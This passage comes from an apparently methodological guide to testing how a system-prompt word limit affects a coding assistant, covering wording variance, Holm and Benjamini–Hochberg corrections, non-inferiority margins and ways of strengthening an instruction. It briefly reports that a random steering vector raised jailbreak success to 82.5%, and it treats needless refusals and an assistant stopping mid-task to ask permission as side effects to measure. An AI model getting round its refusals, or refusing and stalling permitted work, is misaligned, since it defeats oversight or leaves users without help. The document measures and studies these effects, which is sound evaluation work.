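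These shares will differ between tests. Wording had only a small effect on two of the three models. A language model wrote the paraphrases, which were probably more alike than wordings from different people would be, so Messing treats the estimates of wording variance as lower bounds. In a separate test of safety judgments, wording accounted for less than 5% of the variance in single scores, while disagreements between judges about particular items accounted for 44%, so adding a second judge would help more there than adding another wording.

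When two models run with the same wordings, any effect that shifts both scores equally cancels out in the comparison. The effect of wording the company's line a particular way doesn't cancel out, because only one arm contains the line.

Before a full test, a pilot can show whether testing several wordings is worth the expense. Messing suggests at least 30 items, three wordings and five runs of each combination, or 450 runs. The company would also need runs without the line. It should estimate the variation separately for code quality and for the judge's scores, since wording may affect them differently.

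The pilot has to separate the effect of wording from chance. Suppose ten wordings are each run once on the same 200 tasks, and their pass rates have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the estimate for wording is $\sqrt{2.5^2-1.5^2}=2$ points. *JudgeSense* (2026) raises the same problem for rewordings of a judge's prompt, where some of the disagreement comes from the judge's own noise. An estimate from only a few wordings is also uncertain. Messing found that with three wordings, 95% intervals contained the true value only 80% to 90% of the time.

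A placebo's effect can also depend on its wording. In the earlier test, the pass count fell by six tasks with the real line and by two with the placebo, but the test used only one wording of each, so phrasing could explain some of that gap. Several placebos would give a fairer comparison. The same applies to the longer paraphrase that Qi and colleagues used as a control.

### Writing wordings that mean the same

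The formula treats the wordings as a random sample from a larger set of interchangeable ones. For Messing, this means that they give the same task, ask for the same output format and call for the same kind of reasoning, and differ only in word choice and sentence structure. No wording should be systematically better than the rest. For the 100-word line, the company might sort its candidates like this:

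| Candidate | Use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the final response to 100 words or fewer. | Yes | The original line |
| Use at most 100 words in the final response. | Yes | Same limit and scope |
| The final response should contain no more than 100 words. | Yes | Same limit and scope |
| Keep the final response to about 100 words. | No | Allows 110 words |
| Keep every message to 100 words or fewer. | No | Covers messages between tool calls |
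| List your changes in 100 words or fewer. | No | Changes the format and content |
| If possible, keep the final response to 100 words or fewer. | No | Weaker |
| NEVER exceed 100 words in the final response. | No | Stronger |

Even a small change to a number in the prompt can matter. Dong and colleagues tried word limits from 50 to 800 on a small Qwen model and found that changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many answers fail. This may show only that the model's answers are unstable, because they set the temperature to 0, where a tiny change in the prompt can lead to a different answer. It is still safer to keep the number the same in every version.

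The company can ask several people and more than one language model to write candidates, without showing them each other's versions. It should include the original line and check all the candidates before seeing any results.

To check meaning, Romanou and colleagues had three experts rate paraphrases from 1 to 5. About 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5, which could mean that the paraphrases were good or that the raters had stopped paying attention. The researchers had mixed in deliberately bad paraphrases, about 5% of the total, to check that raters used the lower end of the scale. The company could include "about 100 words" as one of its deliberately bad paraphrases.

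A language model can check each wording first. Dong and colleagues gave their model the code that would score each answer, so that it could compare the wording with the exact rule. It caught 898 of 900 requests in which they had deliberately put errors. For the 100-word line, this check should catch a changed number or an added "about", but it can't catch a change of emphasis, because the word-counting code is the same for a polite request and a stern order.

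To check that the wordings are equally forceful, raters can compare them in pairs and choose which sounds more binding. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) labelled 2,000 real prompts by the force of the request, how directly it was made, what it asked for and whether it contained politeness markers. Raters can use these labels to know what to look for. The company could require all its wordings to be direct requests with the same content and no "please", words in capitals or threats.

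Politeness may matter less than one would expect. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) compared polite and commanding prompts by asking GPT-4o each question 100 times. The model did better on some questions with one tone and on some with the other, but the differences mostly disappeared when averaged across questions. The report measured accuracy, though, and tone could still affect how strictly a model obeys a word limit. A deliberately stronger wording belongs in a separate experiment on instruction strength, because including it here would mix the effect of force with the effect of phrasing.

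Once the runs have started, the company shouldn't drop a wording because its results look odd, since that would make the instruction's effect seem more consistent than it is. If one wording breaks the parser, the company can report the average with and without that wording and explain why.

### One line or a kind of instruction

If the company only wants to know whether to ship this exact line, it doesn't need to test other wordings, because users will never see their effects. The wording term drops out of the formula, and the company should use its runs to test the line as written on more tasks and with more repeats. It should test the line again after any edit, even one that seems trivial.

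A general claim, such as "a 100-word limit makes this assistant worse at coding", has to be tested with several wordings of the instruction, and its uncertainty interval has to account for how much the effect varies between them. The claim applies only to the kinds of wording tested. Ten phrasings of a 100-word limit on one assistant provide little evidence about a 300-word limit or a different model.

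Anthropic's ablation linked the word limit in its own prompt to a 3% drop in coding performance. That was a reason to remove the line from that prompt, but without tests of other wordings, it is weak evidence that word limits in general harm coding.

Knowing both effects can help the company choose a fix. If the score drops 3 points with the exact line and by the same amount on average across ten wordings, rewording probably won't help, and the company should consider a looser limit. If the average drop is close to zero, the original wording is the more likely cause, and a different one may solve the problem. If the company picks the best-scoring of the ten wordings, it should measure that one again on held-out tasks.

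## Testing many behaviours at once and showing that nothing got worse

The 100-word line could affect much more than code, so the company also measures missing warnings, needless refusals, how many files the assistant reads before an edit, and so on. Each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. If the line changes nothing and the company runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is

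$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

Tests that share tasks are usually correlated, which lowers this figure but doesn't solve the problem. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Comparing all six pairs gave at least one false alarm in 19% of simulations, compared with the 26% expected from independent tests.

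### Holm's procedure and the false discovery rate

Suppose six of the 20 tests have p-values below 0.05 (illustrative):

| Rank | Behaviour that got worse | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needed facts stated | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | Warnings about deleted data | 0.004 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | Relevant files read before an edit | 0.008 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
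| 4 | Code, when the user asks for a detailed explanation | 0.009 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | Naming conventions followed | 0.030 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |
| 6 | Harmless requests accepted | 0.045 | 0.0033 | 0.0150 |

Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Here it stops at the second, so only the loss of needed facts counts as significant. The procedure keeps the chance of any false positives among the 20 tests to at most 5%, however the tests are correlated.

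The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false alarms among the results it flags. It compares the $k$-th smallest p-value with $0.05k/20$, finds the largest p-value that is below its threshold, and flags that result and every result with a smaller p-value. Here the largest is the fourth, so the procedure flags four behaviours, including the third, whose p-value is above its own threshold. This keeps the false discovery rate to at most 5% if the tests are independent or positively correlated.

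Benjamini–Hochberg suits screening because a false lead requires only a follow-up test, while a missed side effect may reach users. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) used it to check whether training models to judge their own abilities had changed which questions they could solve. The procedure flagged 32 of 4,848 comparisons, all of them in coding. Without a correction, chance alone could have produced up to about 240 flags.

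Holm's correction suits a release decision, where one false alarm could make the company abandon a useful change. But its stricter threshold also makes real harm harder to detect, so finding no significant harm after the correction is not a reason to ship.

Either correction has to cover every test the company ran, including unreported ones. When Chandrahas re-examined a published ranking of nine models, the correction covered all 36 pairs, although only the eight gaps between adjacent models were of interest. Three of those gaps were not significant.

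### Finding candidates on one half and confirming them on the other

The company can also divide its tasks into two halves before it runs anything. On the first half it can search freely, reading transcripts and inventing new measures as it goes. It then writes down each candidate effect, how it will measure it and which direction it expects, and tests only those candidates on the second half. With four candidates, Holm's first threshold is 0.0125 instead of 0.0025. The results might be as follows (illustrative):

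| Candidate | Loss in first half | Loss in second half | p-value in second half | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about deleted data | 9 points | 7 points | 0.002 | Yes |
| Needed facts stated | 8 points | 6 points | 0.011 | Yes |
| Code, when the user asks for a detailed explanation | 15 points | 5 points | 0.24 | No |
| Relevant files read before an edit | 12 points | 1 point | 0.61 | No |

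The company should report the losses measured on the second half, because it picked the candidates for their large losses on the first half. The loss on code is unconfirmed, but a 5-point loss would matter if it were real, so the company should write more code tasks to check it.

Splitting the tasks in half makes the standard error of each half about 1.4 times that of the full set. Rerunning the first half's tasks can't replace testing on the second half, because the noise from the choice of tasks would stay the same. Tasks from one codebase should stay in the same half, or the second half will partly repeat the first.

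### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no harm"

Finding no significant change doesn't show that the line is harmless, because a small test will rarely find anything. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 public comparisons between language models and compressed versions that store their numbers less precisely. In 71% of them, the data neither showed a significant difference in accuracy nor ruled out one of 2 points or more.

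Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None was based on a test against a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would count as negligible. Of the 11 claims that gave enough detail to assess, 10 had enough test questions to show that the difference was within 2 points, if the true difference was zero.

### The non-inferiority test

The non-inferiority margin, $m$, is the largest loss that the company will accept, fixed in advance. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that the line does nothing. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the line does unacceptable harm, and asks whether the data rule that out:

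$$H_0:\ \Delta\le -m \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ \Delta>-m$$

*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) develops this test for two systems scored on the same items, using a standard error that allows for groups of related items. The simplest way to run it is to check whether the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference is above $-m$. A line whose true loss is exactly $m$ then has about a 2.5% chance of passing.

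Take two illustrative studies that both observe a loss of 1 point:

| | Small study | Large study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 | 5,000 |
| Passed only without the line | 12 | 300 |
| Passed only with the line | 10 | 250 |
| Standard error | 2.3 points | 0.47 points |
| 95% interval | −5.6 to +3.6 | −1.9 to −0.1 |
| Significant difference? | No | Yes |
| Rules out a 5-point loss? | No | Yes |

The large study is much better evidence that the line is tolerable, because it shows that the harm, though probably real, is less than 2 points. Someone who looked only at significance would approve the line after the small study and reject it after the large one.

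*NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found that four of 12 models did detectably better in one language than the other, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within its 10-point margin. It used an equivalence test, which checks that differences are within the margin in both directions. The company has no reason to limit improvements, so a non-inferiority test suits it better. A 10-point margin would also be far too wide for a word limit.

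Whether testing several behaviours requires a correction for multiple comparisons depends on the decision. If the line ships only when all 20 behaviours pass, the company needs no correction to guard against releasing a harmful line, because that line would have to pass the test for the behaviour it damages, and the chance of that is at most 2.5%. But a harmless line with a 90% chance of passing each test has only a 12% chance of passing all 20, if the tests are independent. The company should therefore test only the few behaviours that matter most for the release decision and use plenty of tasks for each.

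A study that publishes a separate claim about each behaviour needs to correct for the number of claims. *PRISM* (2026), which studied changing the internal activations of tool-using models, made five equivalence claims. It divided a one-sided 5% error rate by five, to 1% per claim, which meant using 98% confidence intervals instead of 90% ones.

### Setting the margin

The margin should depend on how much a loss would harm users. If the assistant handles 50,000 tasks a day, a 1-percentage-point drop in the pass rate means 500 more failures daily, and the company has to decide whether shorter messages are worth that. The margin should be much smaller for missing warnings about deleted data than for missing file names.

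Drug regulators face the same choice when a new treatment only has to be about as good as an old one. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) strongly discourages setting or changing a margin after the results are in, because nobody can then show that the results didn't influence it. *PRISM* used a margin of 7 points that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known. The paper rightly labels this analysis exploratory.

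The agency also objects to applicants choosing a margin to suit the size of trial they can run. If the company can't run enough tasks to rule out a loss that matters, it should say so. The agency also doesn't let applicants widen a margin for benefits they expect but haven't demonstrated. The company would therefore have to measure whether users prefer shorter messages before accepting any loss of code quality in exchange for them.

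Smaller margins require many more questions. Singh estimates that a typical comparison on MMLU needs 962 questions for a margin of 3 points, 2,164 for 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point, assuming there is no true difference. If the true loss were half the margin, the comparison would need about four times as many.

A poor test is also more dangerous here than in a search for harm. Tasks that are too easy make the company miss harm in a search, but in a non-inferiority test they make the two arms look alike, so a harmful line passes. The company can guard against this by adding a third arm it knows is worse, such as the same assistant with its reasoning effort turned down. If the tests don't detect that loss, passing them doesn't show that the line is harmless.

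### Losses that an average hides

Suppose that 250 of the 5,000 tasks in the large study came from users who asked for a detailed explanation. If 35 of the net loss of 50 tasks fell in that group, its score would have dropped by 14 points and everyone else's by 0.3. The average would still have passed a test with a 2-point margin.

The company should set a margin for each group it cares about and include extra tasks from the small groups. If results change as often as in the rest of the study, 250 tasks give an interval of about ±4 points, which is too wide to show that a group stayed within a 2-point margin, even if the line did no harm.

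Kübler and colleagues compared ways of combining many benchmarks into one test for losses. Their pooled test treats all the questions as one large set. Their "max drop" test takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss and uses simulation to correct for that selection. In their simulations, the pooled test was best when the loss was spread across benchmarks, and max drop was best when only one was affected. One compressed Llama model lost 0.11 points overall, with a p-value of 0.21 from the pooled test and 0.014 from max drop. The low max drop p-value could reflect a loss on one benchmark that barely changes the average, or it could be a false alarm, since they tested 17 variants.

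Gains and losses can also cancel within a single benchmark. In Singh's collection, 145 comparisons had exactly the same accuracy before and after compression, and in 128 of them this was because gains and losses cancelled.

### The July 2026 cut to Claude Code's system prompt

Anthropic announced in July 2026 that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar as saying that examples tend to constrain the newer models.

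Anthropic dropped examples and repeated instructions, but it moved its guidance on code review and verification into separate files that the assistant loads when needed. It also replaced the old rule against comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code. Some of the missing 80% therefore still reaches the model, so the result doesn't show that the deleted text was useless.

The announcement doesn't name the evaluations or give any scores, number of tasks, interval or margin. It supports only the claim that Anthropic ran coding tests and detected no loss. The true effect could be a gain, no change, or a loss too small for those tests to detect, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how large a loss the tests could have missed. Anthropic's earlier tests had also found no loss from the word limit it withdrew in April.

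There is some reason to believe the cut was harmless. Cat Wu told Willison that the team uses a suite of external evaluations and a larger internal one. Willison also quotes OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5.6, which reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding runs, although OpenAI's models and prompts were different from the team's.

The claim covers only coding. Wu said that the team first evaluates capability, such as whether Claude fixes the bug and passes the tests, and is still building evaluations for behaviours that annoy users. One of her examples was Claude stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. The shorter prompt could make Claude do this more often without lowering its coding scores. Older models keep the full prompt, so the result doesn't apply to them.

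Singh proposes five things that any claim of this kind should report. For Claude Code, they might look like this (all figures illustrative):

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Margin, fixed in advance | 1.5 points |
| Paired result | −0.2 points, 95% interval −1.2 to +0.8 |
| Changed results | 224 tasks newly failed, 216 newly passed |
| Tasks run, and tasks the margin required | 4,000 run, about 3,800 required |
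| Result of every task | Released |

These figures would show that the average loss on such tasks was below 1.5 points. Anthropic could release the passes and failures under anonymous task numbers to keep the tasks private. To support a broader claim, it would also need results for each kind of task, tests of behaviour outside coding, and evidence that its evaluations can detect a prompt known to do harm.

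### Comparing several versions of a prompt

Suppose the company is choosing between no line, the 100-word line, the same line with an exception for complex tasks, and "be brief". Four versions make six pairs. Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with one overall test, based on a model of the score of version $m$ on task $i$:

$$s_{i,m}=\mu+\alpha_m+\delta_i+\gamma_{i,m}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the effect of the version, $\delta_i$ is how easy the task is for every version, and $\gamma_{i,m}$ is what remains. A repeated-measures analysis of variance then calculates

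$$F=\frac{\text{mean square between versions}}{\text{mean square of the residuals}}$$

A large $F$ means the versions differ by more than chance would explain. With two versions, the test is equivalent to the paired comparison.

Separating out $\delta_i$ makes the test more sensitive. Mandujano Reyes compared six small models on 1,497 shared questions and got a p-value of 0.0005, while an analysis that ignored the fact that the models had answered the same questions gave 0.013. The method is approximate for pass-or-fail scores, so the result is worth checking with the Friedman test, which uses ranks. In this comparison, the two tests agreed. If the overall result is significant, the company can then test each pair of models, using Holm's correction. In the six-model comparison, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after.

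The company may not need to compare every pair of prompts. If it only wants to compare each new version with the unchanged prompt, it runs three tests instead of six, and Holm's first threshold rises from 0.0083 to 0.0167. It has to choose this before seeing the results.

A non-significant overall test doesn't show that the versions are equally good, so each candidate still needs its own non-inferiority test against the unchanged prompt. These tests do need a correction, because the company will ship a version if any candidate passes, and each extra candidate is another chance for a harmful one to get through. With three candidates, 98.3% intervals keep the overall chance of that to 2.5% at most.

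## Varying the strength of an instruction

If the company only tests the assistant with and without the line, it can't tell whether quality declines steadily as the assistant becomes more obedient or stays level at first and then drops. To find out, it has to vary the instruction strength, which is how hard the prompt or the decoding method pushes the model towards short messages. Teams can do this in six main ways, which require different kinds of access.

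| Way of varying the strength | What a team needs access to |
|---|---|
| Rewording or repeating the instruction | The prompt |
| Changing the limit or the number of constraints | The prompt |
| Contrastive decoding | The model's score for every possible next token |
| Attention boosting | The attention weights inside the model |
| Activation steering | The activations inside the model |
| Training checkpoints | Versions of the model saved during training |

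Customers of a hosted model can usually use only the first two. For the others, the company would need a model whose weights it can download, and the results might not apply to the model its users have.

### Wording, repetition and emphasis

The simplest scale keeps the limit at 100 words and makes the wording firmer. It might start with "We prefer final responses of 100 words or fewer", move to the original line, and end with "The final response must never exceed 100 words". The company should measure adherence at each step, because firmer wording doesn't always increase it.

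Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The system prompt mentioned an environmental regulation that favoured certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. The researchers varied the verb and counted how often each model chose a certified supplier. These are the results for four of the models when the prompt mentioned no fine:

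| Model | "Requires", "mandates" or "must use" | "Should use" or "expects" | "Recommends" or "encourages" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 94% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 4% |

The same scale of verbs had no effect on one model and worked almost like an on/off switch for another. Grok chose a certified supplier 60% of the time when the prompt said only that a regulation existed, and less often when the prompt used "recommends" or "encourages".

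Grok's choice was arguably correct, since a buyer is free to ignore a recommendation. Weaker wording changes what counts as following the instruction, as well as the instruction's strength. An assistant that writes 150 words about a complicated change has not disobeyed a preference for messages under 100 words. The company should therefore report the share of messages under 100 words at each step, but not count every longer message as a failure.

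Firm wording can also reduce compliance. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models to answer short questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, complied 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" but only 40.8% with "Never use more or fewer than N words". The negative phrasing probably explains most of that drop, because compliance was about the same (39.0%) with "Do not use more or fewer than N words".

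In a test of nine models by Zhan and colleagues, the position of the number in the instruction affected compliance more than the force of the wording. A longer positive wording lowered compliance from 54.9% to 48.2%, and one that put the number at the end of the sentence lowered it to 36.7%. If the company adds emphasis in a way that also moves the number, it could mistake the effect of position for an effect of strength. These effects may be smaller for the 100-word line, because an upper limit is easier to meet than an exact count.

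Ordering the wordings by intuition may also be unreliable. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) ranks "have to" last of four expressions of obligation, below "should". The pairwise ratings suggested earlier for matching wordings by force can also be used to order them.

Repeating an instruction is another way to strengthen it, but repetition can improve accuracy by itself. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that giving the whole prompt twice improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and worsened none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help. In *Replay Before You Reply* (2026), repeating the question raised accuracy by an average of 3.1 points when the prompt asked for a direct answer, but by only 0.7 points with the default prompt. If the company repeated its entire prompt to strengthen one line, the gain from repetition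 could hide a loss in accuracy caused by the stronger instruction. It should repeat only that line, and run another arm that repeats a placebo instruction.

Models have complied much more often when prompts used capital letters and reminders, but the evidence doesn't separate the effects of the two. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models a formatting rule together with questions from standard benchmarks. Compliance was between 67% and 88% with plain prompts, and between 90% and 100% when the prompt had a heading in capitals that called the rule important and a closing reminder to follow it. However, only the plain prompts included a separate writing task, so some of the improvement may have come from giving the models less to do.

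With the emphatic prompt, accuracy on MMLU was 6 to 10 points lower than with no formatting rule. That comparison adds both the rule and the emphasis, so the rule alone may have caused the loss. To measure the effect of emphasis, the company needs to run the same tasks with the rule stated plainly and with the rule stated emphatically.

### Changing the limit

Limits of 400, 200, 100 and 50 words also form a scale, but each limit is a different demand. A tighter limit makes more of the loss unavoidable. To estimate the unavoidable part, the company can have people shorten the messages written without any limit, keeping as many of the needed facts as they can. The results might look like this (illustrative):

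| Word limit | Messages within the limit | Needed facts stated by the assistant | Needed facts kept by human editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 90% |
| 400 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| 200 | 95% | 88% | 90% |
| 100 | 91% | 82% | 87% |
| 50 | 70% | 64% | 70% |

With a 50-word limit, the share of needed facts that the assistant states falls by 26 points compared with no limit. The editors' share falls by 20, so the side effect is 6 points. With a 100-word limit, the assistant loses 8 points and the editors lose 3, so the side effect is 5 points. Users lose far more of the facts they need at 50 words, but the side effect is about the same size.

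Adherence is also measured against a different limit in each row. It falls from 98% to 70% as the limit tightens, even though the messages get shorter. A plot of facts against adherence would therefore make it look as if stricter obedience helped the assistant state more facts. The company should plot quality against message length if it wants to know how much quality is lost when messages get shorter. To measure the side effects of stricter obedience, it should keep the limit at 100 words and vary something else.

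Adding constraints also changes how hard an instruction is to follow. Mittal found that models became much less likely to satisfy every constraint as the number grew, and Qi and colleagues' keyword test, described earlier, also varied the number of constraints. Constraints may differ in difficulty, so adding a second may make the instruction much harder to follow, while adding a third makes less difference.

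### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding leaves the instruction's wording alone and changes how the model picks each token. The model processes the conversation twice, once with the target system prompt and once with a default prompt. Each pass gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, then sample from

$$p_\alpha=\operatorname{softmax}\big(z_{\text{sys}}+\alpha(z_{\text{sys}}-z_{\text{def}})\big)$$

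Here $z_{\text{sys}}$ and $z_{\text{def}}$ are the logits under the two prompts, and softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. At $\alpha=0$ the model follows the system prompt as usual, and at $\alpha=-1$ it behaves as if it had only the default prompt. Values above 0 exaggerate the difference the system prompt makes.

Suppose the assistant has written "I added purge.py" and has three candidates for the next token. A full stop ends the sentence, a comma would introduce a warning that the script permanently deletes orders, and "to" would introduce its purpose (illustrative):

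| Next token | $z_{\text{sys}}$ | $z_{\text{def}}$ | Probability at $\alpha=0$ | Logit at $\alpha=1$ | Probability at $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 2 | 1 | 57.6% | 3 | 84.4% |
| Comma | 1 | 2 | 21.2% | 0 | 4.2% |
| "to" | 1 | 1 | 21.2% | 1 | 11.4% |

For the full stop, the new logit is $2+1\times(2-1)=3$. The chance of starting the warning falls from about 1 in 5 to 1 in 24, although the prompt contained no instruction to leave out warnings.

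The method can also give a high probability to a token that neither prompt makes likely. Suppose a fourth, nonsensical token has logits of −2 with the system prompt and −5 with the default one. Its probability at $\alpha=0$ is about 1%. At $\alpha=2$ its logit becomes $-2+2\times3=4$, the same as the full stop's, and its probability rises to nearly half. An incoherent answer at high $\alpha$ may therefore result from the formula and have little to do with obeying the instruction.

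The default prompt determines what the method strengthens. Dong, Hu and colleagues mostly used a generic "helpful assistant" prompt, so $\alpha$ amplified everything in the system prompt. The company can strengthen only the word limit by using its full system prompt, minus that line, as the default. The method takes about twice as much computation as ordinary decoding.

### Boosting attention

Attention boosting makes the model give more weight to the instruction's tokens when it computes the next one. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, introduced a simple version called InstABoost. Before the model turns its attention scores into weights, InstABoost adds a constant $B$ to the score of every instruction token:

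$$S'_{ij}=\begin{cases}S_{ij}+B & \text{if token } j \text{ belongs to the instruction}\\ S_{ij} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This multiplies the instruction's weights by $M=e^B$ before the model rescales all the weights to add up to 1. If the instruction originally had a share $a$ of the attention, its new share is

$$a'=\frac{Ma}{Ma+1-a}$$

An instruction that starts with 10% of the attention would get 36% at $M=5$ and 68% at $M=19$. The share for everything else, including the user's request, would drop from 90% to 64% and then to 32%. Too strong a boost can therefore make the model neglect the task.

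SpotLight, an earlier method, aims to give the instruction at least a target share of attention, $\psi_{\text{target}}$. Wherever the instruction's share $\psi$ is below the target, SpotLight multiplies the instruction's weights by $\psi_{\text{target}}/\psi$ before rescaling. The boost is strongest where the instruction was getting the least attention, which may be where the rest of the prompt mattered most.

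Extra attention can also make a model discuss its instructions. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, told a small Qwen model to answer only in French and boosted its attention to that prompt. The share of outputs whose second half discussed the instruction rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Xiang had made the model write to a fixed length, so much of this was filler after the story had ended. In conversations where the model could end its own replies, the later replies echoed the instruction no more than usual, but replies were about 10% shorter.

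### Steering activations

Activation steering changes the numbers that a model passes from one layer to the next. To find the direction that represents an instruction, researchers run the same requests with and without it and average the difference in activations. With $h_i^+$ and $h_i$ as the activations for request $i$ with and without the instruction,

$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i^+-h_i), \qquad h'=h+c\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

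The weight $c$ sets the strength. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) used this on small, now-old models in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*. They built one vector from instructions to be brief, then asked Phi-3 for a film plot. The answer shrank from 324 words at $c=0$ to 203 at $c=10$, 81 at $c=20$ and 23 at $c=40$. The vector has no built-in length limit, so it keeps shortening answers that are already under 100 words.

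To keep a word out of the answers, Stolfo and colleagues first tried adding a vector made from instructions to avoid it, but this often made the word more likely. Subtracting a vector made from instructions to include the word worked better. To measure quality, they had GPT-4o write up to five yes-or-no questions about each request and check the answers against them. As they increased the vector's weight, Phi-3 avoided the word more often, but its quality score gradually fell. The average loss was very small at the weights they chose using separate validation tasks, so a single test at a moderate strength would have missed most of the trade-off.

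### How the internal methods fail

Guardieiro and colleagues compared attention boosting with activation steering (DiffMean is one such method) on 15 tasks, using Llama-3-8B. In one example, the model had to sound sad while explaining how it would define art. A judge model scored answers from 0 to 2 for fluency and for relevance, meaning whether they tried to answer the question.

| Method | Strength setting | Fluency | Relevance |
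|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| DiffMean | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| SpotLight | 20% target | 1 | 2 |
| SpotLight | 40% target | 1 | 0 |
| InstABoost | $M=3$ | 2 | 2 |
| InstABoost | $M=19$ | 1 | 2 |

At the higher settings, DiffMean produced repetitive nonsense, while SpotLight produced readable sentences about sadness that never mentioned art. Average scores followed the same pattern on the two tasks where the researchers varied the strength, with activation methods losing fluency, SpotLight losing relevance, and InstABoost losing only a little of either.

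The strength settings have different units, so comparing methods at the "same" strength would be wrong. At the settings chosen for the main comparison, SpotLight succeeded on 93% of the emotion tests and InstABoost on 88%, compared with 69% for the instruction alone. Because InstABoost followed the instruction nearly as often and kept its answers relevant even at its strongest setting, SpotLight's loss of relevance more likely comes from how it redistributes attention than from sounding sad. The relevance score did not measure whether answers were correct, though, so InstABoost could still have lost accuracy.

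### Training checkpoints

A team that trains its own model to follow prompts more strictly can save checkpoints during training and run the same prompt on each. *SEIF* (2026), for example, trains models to follow 24 kinds of constraint, including length and layout. Later checkpoints should follow the prompt more closely, but such training can also make answers worse in general, as it did in Yoon and colleagues' experiment.

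The team should therefore run every checkpoint with and without the line, as in the earlier comparison of an older and a newer model. It could also train a second model for as long on similar data, but without the reward for adherence, to see how much the results change with any kind of training.

### Separating the method from adherence

Relying on a single method can be misleading, as an experiment by Guardieiro and colleagues shows. On their jailbreak tasks, where success means getting the model to answer harmful requests, the success rate was 0.6% without steering and 82.5% with a random steering vector, higher than with any of the methods designed for the purpose. A team that steered its assistant towards brevity and saw fewer refusals could wrongly blame brevity when almost any disturbance of the activations would have had the same effect.

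Each internal method therefore needs its own placebo. For activation steering, this can be a random vector of the same size. For attention boosting, Xiang applied the same boost to a stretch of ordinary text as long as the prompt. On a very small model, boosting the prompt made the model 16.1% worse at predicting text, as measured by perplexity, and the placebo made it 10.3% worse. Much of the damage from boosting the prompt therefore probably came from distorting attention, regardless of which text was boosted.

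A method's side effects can depend on how it is set up. Dong, Hu and colleagues tested contrastive decoding on Llama-3.1-8B with two different contrast prompts. The model refused just over 60% of plainly off-topic questions with either prompt, but it accepted 73% of permitted questions with the first and 96% with the second. It also refused more of the disguised off-topic questions with the first prompt, so the two setups weren't equally strict in every way.

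The best check is to reach the same adherence by two methods that work differently. Suppose 140 of the company's 200 tasks pass without the line, 132 pass with firmer wording, and 122 pass with contrastive decoding. Suppose also that both methods keep 95% of messages within 100 words. If the difference between the methods is more than chance, contrastive decoding itself caused 10 of its 18 losses, because firmer wording reached the same adherence with only eight. The other eight may be due to adherence, but a third method might avoid some of those too.

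If both methods cause similar losses, that is evidence that adherence itself is the cause. Stolfo and colleagues found something like this for formatting rules, where steering without a written instruction lowered quality only slightly more than writing the instruction in the prompt. The evidence is weaker when the two methods could share a flaw. For instance, InstABoost and SpotLight both take attention away from the user's request, which could explain a loss under both.

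Customers of a hosted model can use two-pass generation as the second method, applying the limit only after the assistant has finished the code. Suppose this gives the same 91% adherence as the original line, but 139 tasks pass instead of 134. Short messages would then be possible without the loss of code quality, which probably came from having the line in the prompt while the assistant wrote the code.

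## Plotting adherence against quality and comparing the curves

Once the company can make its word limit stronger or weaker, it can find out how much quality drops with each gain in adherence. It runs the same 200 tasks at every strength, measures adherence and quality each time, and plots one against the other to get an adherence–quality curve. The original test, with and without the line, gives only two points on this curve.

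### Drawing the curve

The company should test the prompt without the line, several moderate strengths and one that is clearly too strong. If quality drops sharply between two neighbouring strengths, it should test another one between them. Suppose its model allows contrastive decoding, which exaggerates the line's effect on the choice of each token. The results might look like this (illustrative):

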